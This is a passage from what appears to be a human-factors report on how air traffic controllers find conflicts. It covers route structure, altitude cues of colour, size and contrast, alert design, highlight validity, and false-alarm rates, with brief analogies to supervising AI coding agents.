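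It is surprising that removing altitude restrictions hurts controllers' performance so little. Suppose that each of 20 aircraft is equally likely to be at any of ten levels 1,000 feet apart. On average, 19 of the 190 pairs will share a level, and the controller can recognise them because their altitudes match. If the aircraft are equally likely to be at any height between the lowest level and the highest, about 40 pairs will be less than 1,000 feet apart, and the controller can no longer find them by looking for matching altitudes. Aircraft at 33,400 and 34,300 feet are too close vertically, but the controller has to subtract to find out.

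Controllers may cope with the extra pairs because many are easy to dismiss for other reasons. In the experiment by Pompanon and Raufaste described earlier, controllers rejected diverging pairs in about two seconds. The extra work may also depend on how irregular the altitudes are. If aircraft ignore the rule about odd and even levels but fly at whole thousands of feet, controllers can still match digits.

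The colour result suggests that a display can supply some of the order that the traffic lacks. People can pick out aircraft of one colour without reading every label, so a controller can see the altitude groups even when the aircraft are scattered across the sector. Colour-coding would work less well if aircraft could fly at any height. With a new colour every 1,000 feet, aircraft at 33,900 and 34,100 feet would have different colours despite being 200 feet apart.

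### Why fixed routes might not help

How could controllers do as well, or better, without routes? The explanations that follow are conjecture.

One possible explanation is crowding. Routes concentrate aircraft on a few lines and leave much of the screen empty. The same number of aircraft on free routes would spread out, so their labels would overlap less. Some of the students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said overlapping labels were a problem, and Histon and Hansman describe them as a daily challenge for working controllers.

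Routes may also create more pairs of aircraft that look like conflicts. When two streams converge on a crossing, every aircraft approaching in one stream is heading for the same point as every aircraft approaching in the other. The controller can't rule out a conflict between any of these pairs from their paths alone, and has to compare arrival times. On free routes, more pairs might be on paths that obviously never meet, so fewer harmless pairs would resemble a conflict.

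Familiarity could matter too. A controller who has worked a sector for years knows where its conflicts tend to occur, but someone looking at an unfamiliar map faces the crowding that routes cause without knowing the trouble spots. If the routes in a search experiment are new to the controllers, the experiment will understate how much routes help them at work. A good test would give controllers traffic from their own sector and from an unfamiliar one, with and without the routes.

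These possibilities would also help reconcile the controllers' results with the students'. In the student experiment, the orderly arrangement confined every conflict to one place, and students could not rule out any pair by altitude. A realistic route network has many crossings, so it narrows the search much less, and controllers can rule out many pairs by altitude whether or not there are routes.

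In *The Impact of Structure on Cognitive Complexity in Air Traffic Control*, Histon (2002) concluded from interviews and traffic records that controllers rely on the structure of their airspace to simplify their work. Controllers can describe how they work now, but few can have known how quickly they would find conflicts without the routes, so their accounts don't establish whether the routes make conflicts easier to find.

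### Running a sector

Finding conflicts on a display is only part of a controller's job. Routes help with the other parts, which include remembering what each aircraft will do next, noticing when one strays, and finding a safe way to move it. In Histon and Hansman's interviews, staff at the Cleveland centre described a rule never to turn Boston traffic more than 20 degrees, because a sharper turn would put it in the way of other aircraft. A rule like this saves controllers from working out a new solution each time, and it makes sense only if the Boston traffic keeps to a familiar path.

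Removing the routes could therefore make the work harder even if search times stayed the same. The simulation by Endsley and colleagues gives some support for this, since controllers knew the positions of fewer aircraft at the higher levels of free flight. But that experiment also changed whether pilots had to ask or tell the controller before deviating, so the traffic layout may not have been the cause.

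Order can also create the wrong expectations. Histon and Hansman warn that controllers who are used to a pattern may interpret new information to fit it. According to SKYbrary, a busy or complacent controller may overlook aircraft that form a small part of the traffic, such as slow business jets. An aircraft that stays on its route but flies much more slowly than the rest is harder to notice on the screen than one that leaves its route, because it looks normal until the aircraft behind has nearly caught up.

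### Who acts, and when?

Free flight would have changed both who keeps aircraft apart and where they fly. In *Air-Ground Integration Experiment*, DiMeo, Sollenberger and colleagues (2002) studied this change with 12 controllers and 6 pilots in linked simulators on opposite coasts of the United States. The controllers worked two sectors modelled on real airspace near Memphis. Each run contained 16 planned conflicts between aircraft converging at narrow angles.

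There were four sets of procedures. In the first, everyone followed the rules of the time. The second kept those rules and gave pilots a display of nearby traffic with conflict alerts. The third and fourth gave crews increasing responsibility for keeping their aircraft apart from others. In all four, controllers had their own software for predicting conflicts.

The researchers concluded that safety had not suffered, but controllers worried about it and reported a higher workload when they shared responsibility with pilots. Controllers could cancel free flight and did so, often because they thought the pilots were waiting too long to resolve a conflict. Pilots preferred the two shared arrangements, especially the one that gave them the most responsibility, and rated both safer than the existing system.

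Software was predicting conflicts for the controllers, so detection was probably not the main difficulty here. The controllers were troubled by having to watch a conflict they already knew about without being sure when the pilots would act. Orderly routes would not remove that uncertainty. An agreed deadline might, for example one that returned control to the ground if a crew had not started to turn four minutes before the predicted loss of separation.

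Controllers in DiMeo and colleagues' simulation also rated their situation awareness as high under all four sets of procedures. This doesn't contradict the lower awareness that Endsley and colleagues measured, because they tested what controllers could remember instead of asking for ratings.

A later NASA simulation produced the opposite result for workload. Lee (2005) reports that when controllers managed some aircraft while the crews of others kept clear of traffic themselves, the controllers' workload depended mainly on the aircraft they managed. They had fewer routine jobs, such as accepting aircraft from the next sector and approving changes of altitude, but they worried about relying too much on automation and losing awareness of the aircraft they weren't managing. The two simulations differed in their tools and procedures as well as in the division of responsibility, so there is no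 way to tell which difference changed the workload. One plausible reason is that controllers find it easier to leave an aircraft alone when its separation is clearly somebody else's job.

### Free route airspace in Europe

In Europe's free route airspace, airlines can plan their own paths between set entry and exit points, but controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. This is closer to the experiments by Remington and colleagues than to the shared-separation simulations, because it changes the routes without changing the controller's responsibility.

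According to SKYbrary, free routes generally reduce the number of conflicts but make the remaining ones harder to identify, because the familiar trouble spots no longer apply and a conflict may arise anywhere. This is operational guidance without figures, and the claim that conflicts become harder to identify fits poorly with the search experiments. The difference could be due to familiarity, since controllers moving to free routes lose the use of years of local knowledge, which people searching an unfamiliar map would not have had.

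Free routes may be safer even if they make conflicts harder to find. Safety depends on how many conflicts a controller misses, which is the number of conflicts multiplied by the chance of missing each one. Suppose a sector on fixed routes has 10 conflicts an hour and the controller misses 1 percent of them, or one every 10 hours. If free routes reduce the number to 7 an hour, the controller will miss one about every 12 hours at a miss rate of 1.2 percent, but one about every 7 hours at 2 percent. The break-even miss rate is about 1.4 percent. These figures are invented and far too high for a real sector, but they illustrate why neither the number of conflicts nor the time people take to find them is enough to determine which routes are safer.

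Time-based control, which regulates when aircraft reach a point, can also keep some order without fixing the whole route. Histon, Li and Hansman (2010) tested it in *Airspace Structure, Future ATC Systems, and Controller Complexity Reduction* and found that it improved controllers' performance and their ratings of traffic complexity. The aircraft must share that point, so the method suits traffic converging on an airport better than aircraft crossing a wide sector on unrelated paths.

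## Does marking agents by colour, size or contrast help?

Marking each aircraft by its altitude may help a controller see the traffic in groups, even when the controller can't put it in order. Remington and colleagues found that colour did this for retired controllers and shortened their detection times. Students also found more conflicts when higher aircraft had larger and darker symbols. These marks describe every agent but, unlike a flashing label, don't show where the problem is, so the supervisor still has to find it.

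### How a visible mark guides the search

People can see something everywhere on a screen, but they can recognise only a few items at a time. Guided search, a theory from 1989, explains how they choose what to look at next. According to *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021), the visual system registers basic features such as colour, size and orientation across the whole scene at once and combines them into a map of priorities. Attention goes to the highest point on the map, then to the next highest, until the person finds the target or gives up. An item gains priority if it differs strongly from its neighbours or shares a feature with the target. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* gives the example of someone who has forgotten where they parked their red car and needs to check only the red cars.

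The layout of a scene can also guide attention, and Wolfe and Horowitz (2017) list it as one of five factors that do. A controller who looks first at a familiar crossing is probably using layout in a similar way.

The search slope is the time that each extra item on the screen adds to a search, and it is lower when a feature such as colour guides people to the target. The slope is about 1 millisecond per item when people look for the one item with an odd colour. It is about 43 milliseconds per item when they look for a 2 among 5s drawn in the style of a digital clock, or 95 if there is no 2 to find. If half of the digits are purple and people know that the 2 is purple, both slopes should halve, because people can ignore the other digits. Search is slowest when people have to look directly at each item. They can look at three or four items a second, so checking everything takes 250 to 350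 milliseconds per item.

Altitude labels belong to this slowest group. People can read text only in the centre of their vision, which covers a centimetre or two of a screen 60 centimetres away. At Wolfe's rates, reading twelve labels once takes three or four seconds, and the controller then has to remember the numbers to compare them. The controller can see a symbol's size or colour without looking straight at it.

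A controller looking for a conflict doesn't know its altitude, so they can't rule out any single aircraft the way someone looking for a lost red car can rule out cars of other colours. They can, however, rule out pairs of aircraft at well-separated altitudes. Twelve aircraft make 66 pairs. Suppose they fly at five well-separated altitudes, in groups of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Each group of three contains 3 pairs and each group of two contains 1, which leaves 9 pairs to check. If symbol size shows altitude, the controller can compare the largest symbols with one another, then the next largest, and so on, without comparing symbols of different sizes.

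The marks have to be clearly different for this to work. People can detect a line tilted half a degree from vertical, but Wolfe reports that a line must differ from its neighbours by roughly 10 to 15 degrees to attract attention. Colour has a similar restriction, so two shades that look different side by side may be too alike to search by.

### Marking altitude by size and contrast

Palmer, Clausner and Kellman tested such marks on 40 psychology students in Los Angeles. The students looked at 120 still pictures of air traffic, each with 2, 7 or 12 aircraft, and pressed one of two keys to report whether they saw a conflict. Half of the pictures contained one. A conflict meant two aircraft in the same altitude band that would reach the same point at the same time if all aircraft flew at the same speed. The five bands were 5,000 feet apart, and every aircraft was within 300 feet of the middle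 of its band.

Every aircraft had a label giving its altitude. Ten students had only the labels to judge altitude by. For another ten, higher aircraft also had larger symbols, from about 9 millimetres across in the lowest band to 22 in the highest. A third group saw darker symbols for higher aircraft against a white background, and a fourth saw symbols that were both larger and darker. Students could get a perfect score using the labels alone, so the symbols' size and darkness only offered an easier way to see the same information.

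Students who had the size cue, with or without contrast, were more accurate than those who had only labels. Contrast alone did not reliably help. Students were nearly as accurate with 12 aircraft marked by both cues as with 7 unmarked ones, and as accurate with 7 marked aircraft as with 2 unmarked ones.

The marks did not make them reliably faster or slower. On average, the group with only labels was the fastest and the group with both cues was the slowest, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra accuracy might still have come from looking for longer.

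Each additional aircraft added about 0.53 seconds when there was a conflict to find and 1.13 seconds when there was not. Palmer and colleagues compare these slopes with averages of 0.015 and 0.033 seconds in typical laboratory searches, so an extra aircraft added about 36 times as much time as an extra item usually does. The students can't have been checking every pair, because the times did not curve upwards as the number of pairs grew. Going from 2 aircraft to 7 adds 20 pairs, and going from 7 to 12 adds 45, so checking every pair would have made the second step add more than twice as much time as the first.

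The slopes also did not differ reliably between the four groups, which counts against the idea that marks let people skip irrelevant pairs. If people had skipped those pairs, each extra aircraft should have added less time. The researchers suggest that the marks instead drew students' attention to conflicts they would otherwise have missed.

### Searching a crowded display

In the first experiment, no picture contained more than one pair of crossing paths, so a student who found a crossing between aircraft at different altitudes could stop there and correctly answer that there was no conflict. In a second experiment, every picture had 12 aircraft and one, two or three crossings, of which at most one was a conflict. The 60 participants were 54 students and 6 employees of HRL Laboratories, where two of the researchers worked. Again, each person saw only one of the four kinds of display.

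Accuracy rose from 68.5 percent with labels alone to 78.5 percent with both cues, in a task where guessing would score 50 percent. People with marked displays answered more than two seconds sooner than those with labels alone, but the difference was reliable only for the group with both cues. That group was faster and more accurate, so looking for longer can't explain its higher accuracy.

The marks saved time mostly on pictures without a conflict. When pictures with a conflict were analysed separately, the marks made no reliable difference to speed. They seem to have helped people conclude that there was no conflict, which is useful because controllers have to do this far more often than find one. Accuracy improved mostly because people missed fewer conflicts, though this pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

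Grouping the aircraft by altitude cuts the number of pairs to check by 86 percent, from 66 to 9, but the marks saved only two seconds. People with marked displays still took about 12 seconds on average, perhaps a seventh less than without marks. A likely reason is that people without marks already dismiss many pairs whose paths obviously never meet, and marking altitude doesn't make the remaining paths easier to judge. With or without marks, people became less accurate as the two aircraft got farther from their crossing point, and the marks helped about equally at every distance.

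### Using two marks for the same property

Size and contrast both showed altitude, so a second mark could have been redundant. Palmer and colleagues tested this by working out what share of the errors each cue removed:

*R* = (error rate without the cue − error rate with it) / error rate without the cue.

If the two cues help independently, the share of errors that remains with both is the product of the shares that remain with each:

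1 − *R*(both) = (1 − *R*(size)) × (1 − *R*(contrast)).

Suppose marking agents by size removes 40 percent of errors and marking them by contrast removes 20 percent. If the two effects are independent, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the errors remain, so using both removes 52 percent. If contrast only prevented errors that size already prevents, using both would remove 40 percent.

In the first experiment, the formula predicted a reduction of 0.53 and the researchers observed 0.56, which is consistent with the two cues being independent. In the second, it predicted 0.37 and they reported 0.28, although their accuracy figures work out to 0.32, which is still below the prediction. Each figure comes from comparing separate groups of only 10 or 15 people, so both the match and the shortfall are uncertain.

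The experiments don't show which cue to choose if a display has room for just one. Size alone reliably improved accuracy only in the first experiment, and contrast alone only in the second.

### Fitting the marks to a working display

The students judged still pictures of level aircraft that all flew at the same speed. Palmer and colleagues chose novices because controllers have years of practice with one kind of display and might have done too well for differences to show. Controllers could therefore gain less than the students did. Raytheon, a defence company, paid for part of the research and owned the marking scheme, and the three researchers were the inventors on its patent.

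Symbols in two of the five bands tested would be too faint under current American rules. The FAA's *Color Use in Air Traffic Control System Displays* (2020), a standard for new and upgraded displays, requires a contrast ratio of at least 3 to 1 between a symbol and its background. On that scale, the students' faintest symbols had a ratio of about 1.9 to 1 and the next faintest about 2.8 to 1. This matters because faint symbols are easier to overlook, and the low aircraft they mark are as likely to be in a conflict as high ones.

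Size has a similar problem. For symbols whose colour doesn't matter, the standard allows heights of about 3.5 to 6 millimetres at the students' viewing distance, but their smallest symbol was 9 millimetres across. Five sizes within that range would be about 0.7 millimetres apart. If attention responds only to coarse differences, steps that small may not guide it.

Climbing and descending aircraft are even harder to mark. A climbing aircraft would grow on the screen as it passed through each altitude band. It would look like the other aircraft at its current altitude, which may not be the ones it is about to meet. Palmer and colleagues left this problem for later research.

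*A Cockpit Display Designed to Enable Limited Flight Deck Separation Responsibility* (Johnson, Battiste and Bochow, 2003) describes a display for free flight that colours other aircraft by their altitude relative to the pilot's own. Aircraft at the same level are white, those above are blue and those below are green. Small labels give the exact altitudes, and an arrow shows that an aircraft is climbing or descending. The pilot can also call up an aircraft's planned route, which is coloured by the same rule. If an aircraft is going to descend from the pilot's level, its route changes from white to green, with a dashed line where the descent takes place.

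Pilots in a simulator were enthusiastic about the colours, but the report covers only their opinions, not how well they detected conflicts. Three colours may be enough in a cockpit because a pilot needs to consider only the pairs of aircraft that include their own, which is 19 of the 190 pairs among 20 aircraft.

A controller could perhaps use this idea by selecting one aircraft, for example before clearing it to a new altitude, and having the display colour the others relative to it. Some support comes from an experiment by Johnston, Horlitz and Edmiston, cited by Palmer and colleagues, in which colour-coding altitude made people better at identifying aircraft within 1,000 feet of a chosen one.

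### How many colours people can use

The FAA standard allows up to 24 colours in one code but advises using as few as possible. Several other standards set the limit between 5 and 8, which the FAA considers poorly justified. The FAA's limit comes from an experiment by Derefeldt and Swartling, who showed seven people 35 colours. Without training, six of the seven reliably named the same 24.

Naming a large patch of colour is much easier than searching for a small one, however. The patches in that experiment were more than five times as high as the smallest symbol the FAA allows when colour matters. Colours look paler when they cover less than about one degree of the visual field (a centimetre at 60 centimetres), and this affects blues most. Colours also tend to look paler away from the centre of gaze, where red and green become hard to tell apart sooner than blue and yellow. A controller therefore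 can't rely on anything like 24 colours to pick out one altitude from the corner of the eye.

Fixed meanings reduce the choice further. The standard has a palette of 11 colours for alerts and other critical information, and it gives seven of them a meaning:

| Colour | Meaning in the FAA standard |
|---|---|
| Red | Emergency that needs immediate action |
| Orange | Unusual condition that needs immediate attention |
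| Yellow | Unusual condition that can wait |
| Green | Normal, or safe to proceed |
| Blue | Advice or information |
| White | Alternative function or condition with no effect on safety |
| Grey | Something the controller can ignore |

That leaves pink, magenta, aqua and brown, one colour too few for the five altitude bands in the student experiments. Using red for the highest band would make every high aircraft look like an emergency. The FAA requires each colour to keep one meaning across a screen and across related systems, so that people don't have to work out which code applies.

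The FAA's own rules on the meaning of green are not entirely consistent. In the general standard, green means that all is well. In *Color Displays-Terminal*, an FAA order covering displays for traffic around airports, labels are white for the aircraft a controller is responsible for and green for other aircraft. Where the two documents differ, the order takes precedence.

Some controllers also can't distinguish all the colours. In 2006, about 0.6 percent of FAA staff had colour-vision defects that doctors had judged acceptable for the job. The standard therefore requires any critical information shown by colour to have a second signal, such as shape, size, text or position. Brightness doesn't count as the second signal, because people with weak red vision may see differences in brightness differently.

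The palette is meant to suit people with and without these defects. In *Evaluation of a New Color Palette for ATC Displays*, Gildea, Willems and colleagues (2020) checked whether it would cause problems on displays already in use. They found no notable problems, and the work led to a change in the standard red. Whether the colours help controllers find conflicts is a separate question.

Size and contrast have another advantage over colour for showing altitude, because they have a natural order. Viewers don't need to learn that a larger symbol means a higher aircraft, but they would have to learn that orange means higher than blue. When two aircraft are just either side of the boundary between altitude bands, a colour code can make them look unrelated, whereas a size code would give them neighbouring sizes, so they would still look fairly similar.

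### Marking the wrong property

The FAA warns that unnecessary colours can clutter the display, slow down searches, make text harder to read and lead people to see groups that mean nothing.

The last of these could harm conflict detection the most. Suppose the display colours the same twelve aircraft by airline instead of altitude, again in groups of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Nine pairs still share a colour, but colour no longer indicates which aircraft can conflict. If each of the 66 pairs is equally likely to be the one in conflict, the chance that it is among those 9 is 14 percent. A controller who checks one colour at a time would usually find no conflict and still have 57 pairs to check.

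Marking a useful property can cause the same trouble if the operator needs to know something else. Colouring aircraft by who is responsible for them shows a controller which crews to talk to, but the two aircraft in a conflict may belong to different controllers. An operator with four drones might want colours for battery level, to see which drone must land first, but two drones with full batteries can still collide. A colour that shows whether an AI coding agent is running or waiting would help a developer notice an unanswered question. The colour would have to show which files each agent is working on to reveal that two are about to change the same file.

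## Do warnings and highlights help, and what happens when they are wrong?

When a display uses colour to show altitude, the supervisor still has to find any conflicts. A warning or highlight marks a specific agent or pair where a computer has detected a possible problem. It helps only if the supervisor notices it. Because the computer is sometimes wrong, the supervisor also has to check the marked agents and keep watching the others.

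### What makes people notice a warning

The SEEV model, which psychologists use to predict where people will look, takes its name from salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly something stands out. Effort is the cost of moving the eyes or head to it. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that something will happen there, and value is how much it would matter to miss it. In its simplest form, the model combines the four for each place on the screen:

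pull on attention = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

Researchers give each term a weight to suit the task. With equal weights and invented scores, a busy crossing near where a controller is looking might score 1 − 0 + 4 + 4 = 9. An unexpected aircraft in a corner of the screen might score 3 − 2 + 0 + 4 = 5, so the controller will probably look at the crossing first. If the aircraft's symbol starts to flash and its salience rises from 3 to 8, its score rises to 10, which is higher than the crossing's.

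*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) describes a later version called NSEEV, which predicts whether people will notice a change and how long they will take. It distinguishes static salience, such as an odd colour, from dynamic salience, such as movement, and treats a change as less noticeable the farther it is from where the person is looking. Its developers have checked its predictions against data on how people detect alerts.

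Several of these factors worked against the controller in a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. An airliner under radar control hit a light aircraft that was not in radio contact with anyone, and 82 people died. The airliner's controller said he had not seen the light aircraft on his display. The light aircraft had no equipment to report its altitude, so it would have appeared as a symbol without a label, and no one had radioed him to expect it.

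The United States later required altitude-reporting equipment around 138 of its busiest airports. Thackray and Touchstone (1990), in *Effects of Monitoring under High and Low Taskload on Detection of Flashing*, suggested that as aircraft without the equipment became rarer, controllers would expect them less and might be worse at spotting the few that remained.

### Flashing and coloured symbols

Thackray and Touchstone tested whether colour or flashing would make intruders easier to notice. They had 64 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The students' main job was to check 16 aircraft for pairs at the same altitude on the same route. They also had to press a button whenever a small triangle, representing an intruder, appeared among similar-sized green dots that represented radar clutter. Only two triangles appeared every half hour, each for up to 90 seconds. Depending on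 the group, the triangles were steady green, steady red, flashing green or flashing red.

Half of the students worked under high load. They had the same number of aircraft to watch as the others, but an alarm went off if they took more than 26 seconds, rather than 90, to find one of the pairs in their main task. Repeated alarms cut their bonus.

| Triangle | Missed under high load | Missed under low load | Average detection time |
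|---|---|---|---|
| Steady green | 9 of 64 | 2 of 64 | 18.0 seconds |
| Steady red | 3 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 10.4 seconds |
| Flashing green | 0 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 5.3 seconds |
| Flashing red | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 3.2 seconds |

The average times slightly exaggerate the benefit of flashing because they count each missed triangle as 90 seconds. Flashing cut the time to detect a green triangle by 71 percent with misses included and by 61 percent without them.

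Colour made the triangles quicker to find, but students still took longer to notice steady triangles of any colour when load was high. They also took longer to notice steady triangles near the corners of the screen than near the middle. Neither load nor position made a reliable difference to how quickly they noticed flashing triangles. Detection slowed in the second hour, but less for flashing triangles than for steady ones.

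Video recordings showed that the students who missed a triangle were scanning the screen at the time. A supervisor can therefore be searching the screen and still miss something, especially when time pressure keeps their attention on another task.

The conditions in this experiment favored flashing because every flashing triangle was a real intruder and the screen never showed more than one critical event at once. Each symbol would stand out less if several flashed together. Thackray and Touchstone also worried about distraction, and recommended that a symbol stop flashing once the controller has touched it to confirm seeing it.

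### Alerts that go unnoticed and alerts that get in the way

Imbert and colleagues tested the kinds of alerts that air traffic controllers use and found that a blinking alert could fail. Thirty specialists from the French civil aviation research centre, five of them controllers, guided a simulated aircraft along a route on a large screen. About every 30 seconds, an alert appeared on another aircraft far from the one they were guiding, and they had to click on it.

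Two of the five kinds of alert were already in use in French control centres. One was a short orange-red word in the aircraft's label, and the other was a coloured word that blinked off for a fifth of every second. The third surrounded the label with four yellow chevrons that moved outwards and back. The fourth showed circles shrinking from the guided aircraft onto the one with the alert. The fifth darkened the rest of the display and made the aircraft vibrate.

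Participants missed 20 of the 240 steady coloured words and 21 of the 240 blinking ones, or about 1 in 12 of each. They missed none of the other 720 alerts. They took about 3 seconds longer to respond to the coloured words than to the other alerts, which more than doubled the response time. Controllers at work might miss a larger share, because real alerts are much rarer.

Flashing worked very well for Thackray and Touchstone but very badly here. Their whole triangle flashed four times a second, whereas the French alert blinked once a second and changed only a few letters in a label. Speed can't fully explain the difference, because the chevrons also moved once a second and nobody missed them. Imbert and colleagues attribute this to the size of the moving area and the jerky way the chevrons sprang back. They also note that people see yellow better than red at the edge of vision. The five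 designs differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each feature contributed.

Participants made more errors in guiding their own aircraft when the strongest alerts, the circles and the darkened screen, appeared than they did with the chevrons. They had been told to deal with alerts immediately, which probably made the interruption worse than it would be for a controller who could finish a task first. But the same instructions applied to the chevrons, which did not hurt the main task as much. The researchers considered the chevrons the best compromise and suggested keeping the more intrusive designs for extreme emergencies, such as an imminent crash.

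Sound can alert controllers who are looking away from the screen, as they often are in an airport tower. It doesn't show where the problem is, so it needs a visual mark as well. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the FAA, advise that an alarm should be loud enough to hear over equipment and conversation but not so loud that it drowns out the radio, which controllers need to resolve the conflict. Controllers had complained that one system's alarms were disruptive even at the lowest volume. A loud alarm may still go unheard, because someone absorbed in a demanding task can fail to notice a sound. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) studied this lapse in simulated air traffic control in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*.

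### When a highlight marks the wrong item

A highlight that everyone notices can still slow people down if it marks the wrong thing. Highlighting validity is the share of highlights that mark the item the person needs. If *v* is the validity, the average search time is

*v* × (time with a correct highlight) + (1 − *v*) × (time with a wrong highlight).

Suppose people need 10 seconds to find an item without highlighting, 4 seconds if the highlight is correct and 14 if it is wrong. A correct highlight saves 6 seconds and a wrong one adds 4, so highlighting saves time on average only if more than 40 percent of highlights are correct. If a wrong highlight added 12 seconds, the break-even point would be 67 percent.

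How much harm a wrong highlight does depends partly on the rest of the display. Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues (1991), in *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance Using Complex Visual Displays*, had people search two Space Shuttle displays, one for orbital manoeuvres and one for navigation. They tested the existing layouts and versions rearranged according to design principles, with the highlight correct, wrong or absent. On the existing layouts, which the researchers considered poor, a correct highlight sped up the search and a wrong one did no measurable harm. On the rearranged displays, highlighting made no reliable difference.

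Highlighting may therefore be partly a remedy for bad layout, since it saves little time when people can already find what they need quickly. Wrong highlights could still cause harm in traffic control. Someone looking for a particular reading knows when they have found it, so they can ignore a highlight on something else. But a controller doesn't know whether there is a conflict at all, and may stop looking after checking a highlighted pair and finding it safe.

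Conflict warnings can also be wrong in two ways, by marking safe pairs or by missing real conflicts. Validity measures only the first kind of error, so a system that marked one obvious conflict and missed nine others would have a validity of 100 percent.

### Why good automation can give mostly false alerts

When conflicts are rare, most alerts can be false even if the automation is very accurate. Suppose a computer checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 2 are in conflict. It detects 95 percent of conflicts and raises a false alarm for 2 percent of safe pairs. On average it will give

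2 × 0.95 = 1.9 real alerts and 998 × 0.02 = about 20 false ones.

Only 1.9 of about 21.9 alerts, or about 9 percent, are real. This automation tells conflicts from safe pairs slightly better than the best supervisor in the earlier table of 1,000 pairs, with a *d′* of about 3.7 compared with 3.5. Its alerts are mostly false because there are 499 safe pairs for every conflict.

The table shows what happens when a designer tries to improve it.

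| Change | Conflicts detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2% | 9% |
| Detect every conflict | 100% | 2% | 9% |
| Cut false alarms to a tenth | 95% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Require stronger evidence, with the same *d′* | 77% | 0.15% | about 50% |

Detecting every conflict hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, because it adds only 0.1 of a real alert. Cutting false alarms raises the share much more, but requires better predictions, for example by knowing that an aircraft is about to turn. Designers can also have the computer alert only when it is more certain, as in the last row. Half of its alerts will then be real, but it will miss 23 percent of conflicts instead of 5 percent. Since a missed conflict can kill people and a false alarm usually wastes a few seconds, designers have good reason to accept many false alarms.

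The same arithmetic would apply to a tool that warned a developer whenever two coding agents changed the same file. If most of those edits could be combined without trouble, most of its warnings would be unnecessary.

### How many real alerts are false?

Alerts in working control centres are often unnecessary, but estimates vary widely, partly because researchers define "false" differently. Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 American facilities and estimated that 81 to 87 percent were a nuisance or unnecessary. Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of alerts in centres handling en-route traffic, or to 44 percent at facilities around airports. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67 percent of the time. Adding these early responses to the alerts that received no response gives about 87 percent for en-route centres and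 about 81 percent for facilities around airports.

This definition of an unnecessary alert is broad because it includes alerts about real conflicts that the controller had already begun to resolve. A later paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), gave lower estimates of 62 and 44 percent, which match the percentages of alerts that received no response.

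In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts and classified 45 percent as false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system covering upper airspace in West Africa that produced 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months. Experts reviewed these alerts and judged 313 false.

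### Do false alarms teach people to ignore alerts?

Many researchers expect a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard too many false alarms respond slowly to a real one or ignore it. Imbert and colleagues cite earlier work by Wickens and Colcombe to support the view that people pay less attention to alerts that are frequent and often false. American accident investigators also found 11 cases between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not see or hear an alert, or did not respond to it properly. But accident reports can't show how common such lapses are, because nobody investigates the alerts that controllers handled well. The 11 cases also don't prove that false alarms were the cause, since an alert can be too faint or too small to notice.

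Wickens and colleagues studied air traffic controllers' everyday work to see whether false alarms teach them to ignore alerts. The share of false alerts ranged from 28 to 58 percent across control centres. Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered ones were real, or that responses were slower. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a conference paper on the study, adds that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more losses of separation.

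The controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came, which probably explains much of the result. Ignoring an alarm only does harm if people depend on it to learn about the danger, and these controllers were finding many of the conflicts themselves. They could also check an alert by looking at the two aircraft, which someone hearing a smoke alarm from another room can't do. Allendoerfer and colleagues likewise found that none of the unanswered alerts in their sample involved an official separation error. The two studies may not be independent, because Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis and both used recordings from five en-route centres.

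The field study is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect among American en-route controllers, but it can't rule the effect out elsewhere. It compared only five centres, and even at the best of them 28 percent of alerts were false, so controllers at all five might have become somewhat less responsive. A rate of 58 percent is also far below the 99 percent in the West African study. And the result depends on controllers searching for conflicts themselves, whereas somebody supervising agents that they can't easily inspect would have to rely more on the alerts.

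One detail of the study offers some support for this. When the two aircraft's paths made a conflict hard to picture, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. In research on alarms, relying on a system usually means assuming all is well when it is silent, and complying means acting on its alerts. If the terms mean the same here, controllers gave the alerts less weight when their own judgement was likely to be worst.

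### The cost of checking each alert

False alerts take up time even if nobody learns to ignore them. In *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*, Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015) recorded the eye movements of 12 experienced Swedish air traffic controllers during realistic training sessions. In some sessions, a tool listed predicted conflicts in a separate window, up to 20 minutes ahead. It marked a pair of aircraft in red if they would pass within 10 nautical miles of each other, twice the usual minimum, so some warnings were bound to be about aircraft that would pass legally.

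In two of the episodes the researchers describe, a controller spent five or six seconds on an alert and looked at 14 to 19 places on the screen. At five seconds each, the 20 false alerts in the base-rate example would take 100 seconds. Some controllers started from the tool and others from their own search. Lundberg and colleagues point out that a controller can't always check every alert and also keep up an independent search of the traffic. If a controller gives up that search to keep pace with the alerts, nobody is left to find the conflicts the computer has missed.

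Allendoerfer and colleagues suggested ways to reduce this problem. A controller who already knows about a conflict could silence the alert, which would return automatically if the situation got worse. Alerts could also start quietly and become more noticeable as the danger grows. A small mark might be enough for a conflict several minutes away, since the controller can look at it when there is time.

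### When the automation misses a conflict

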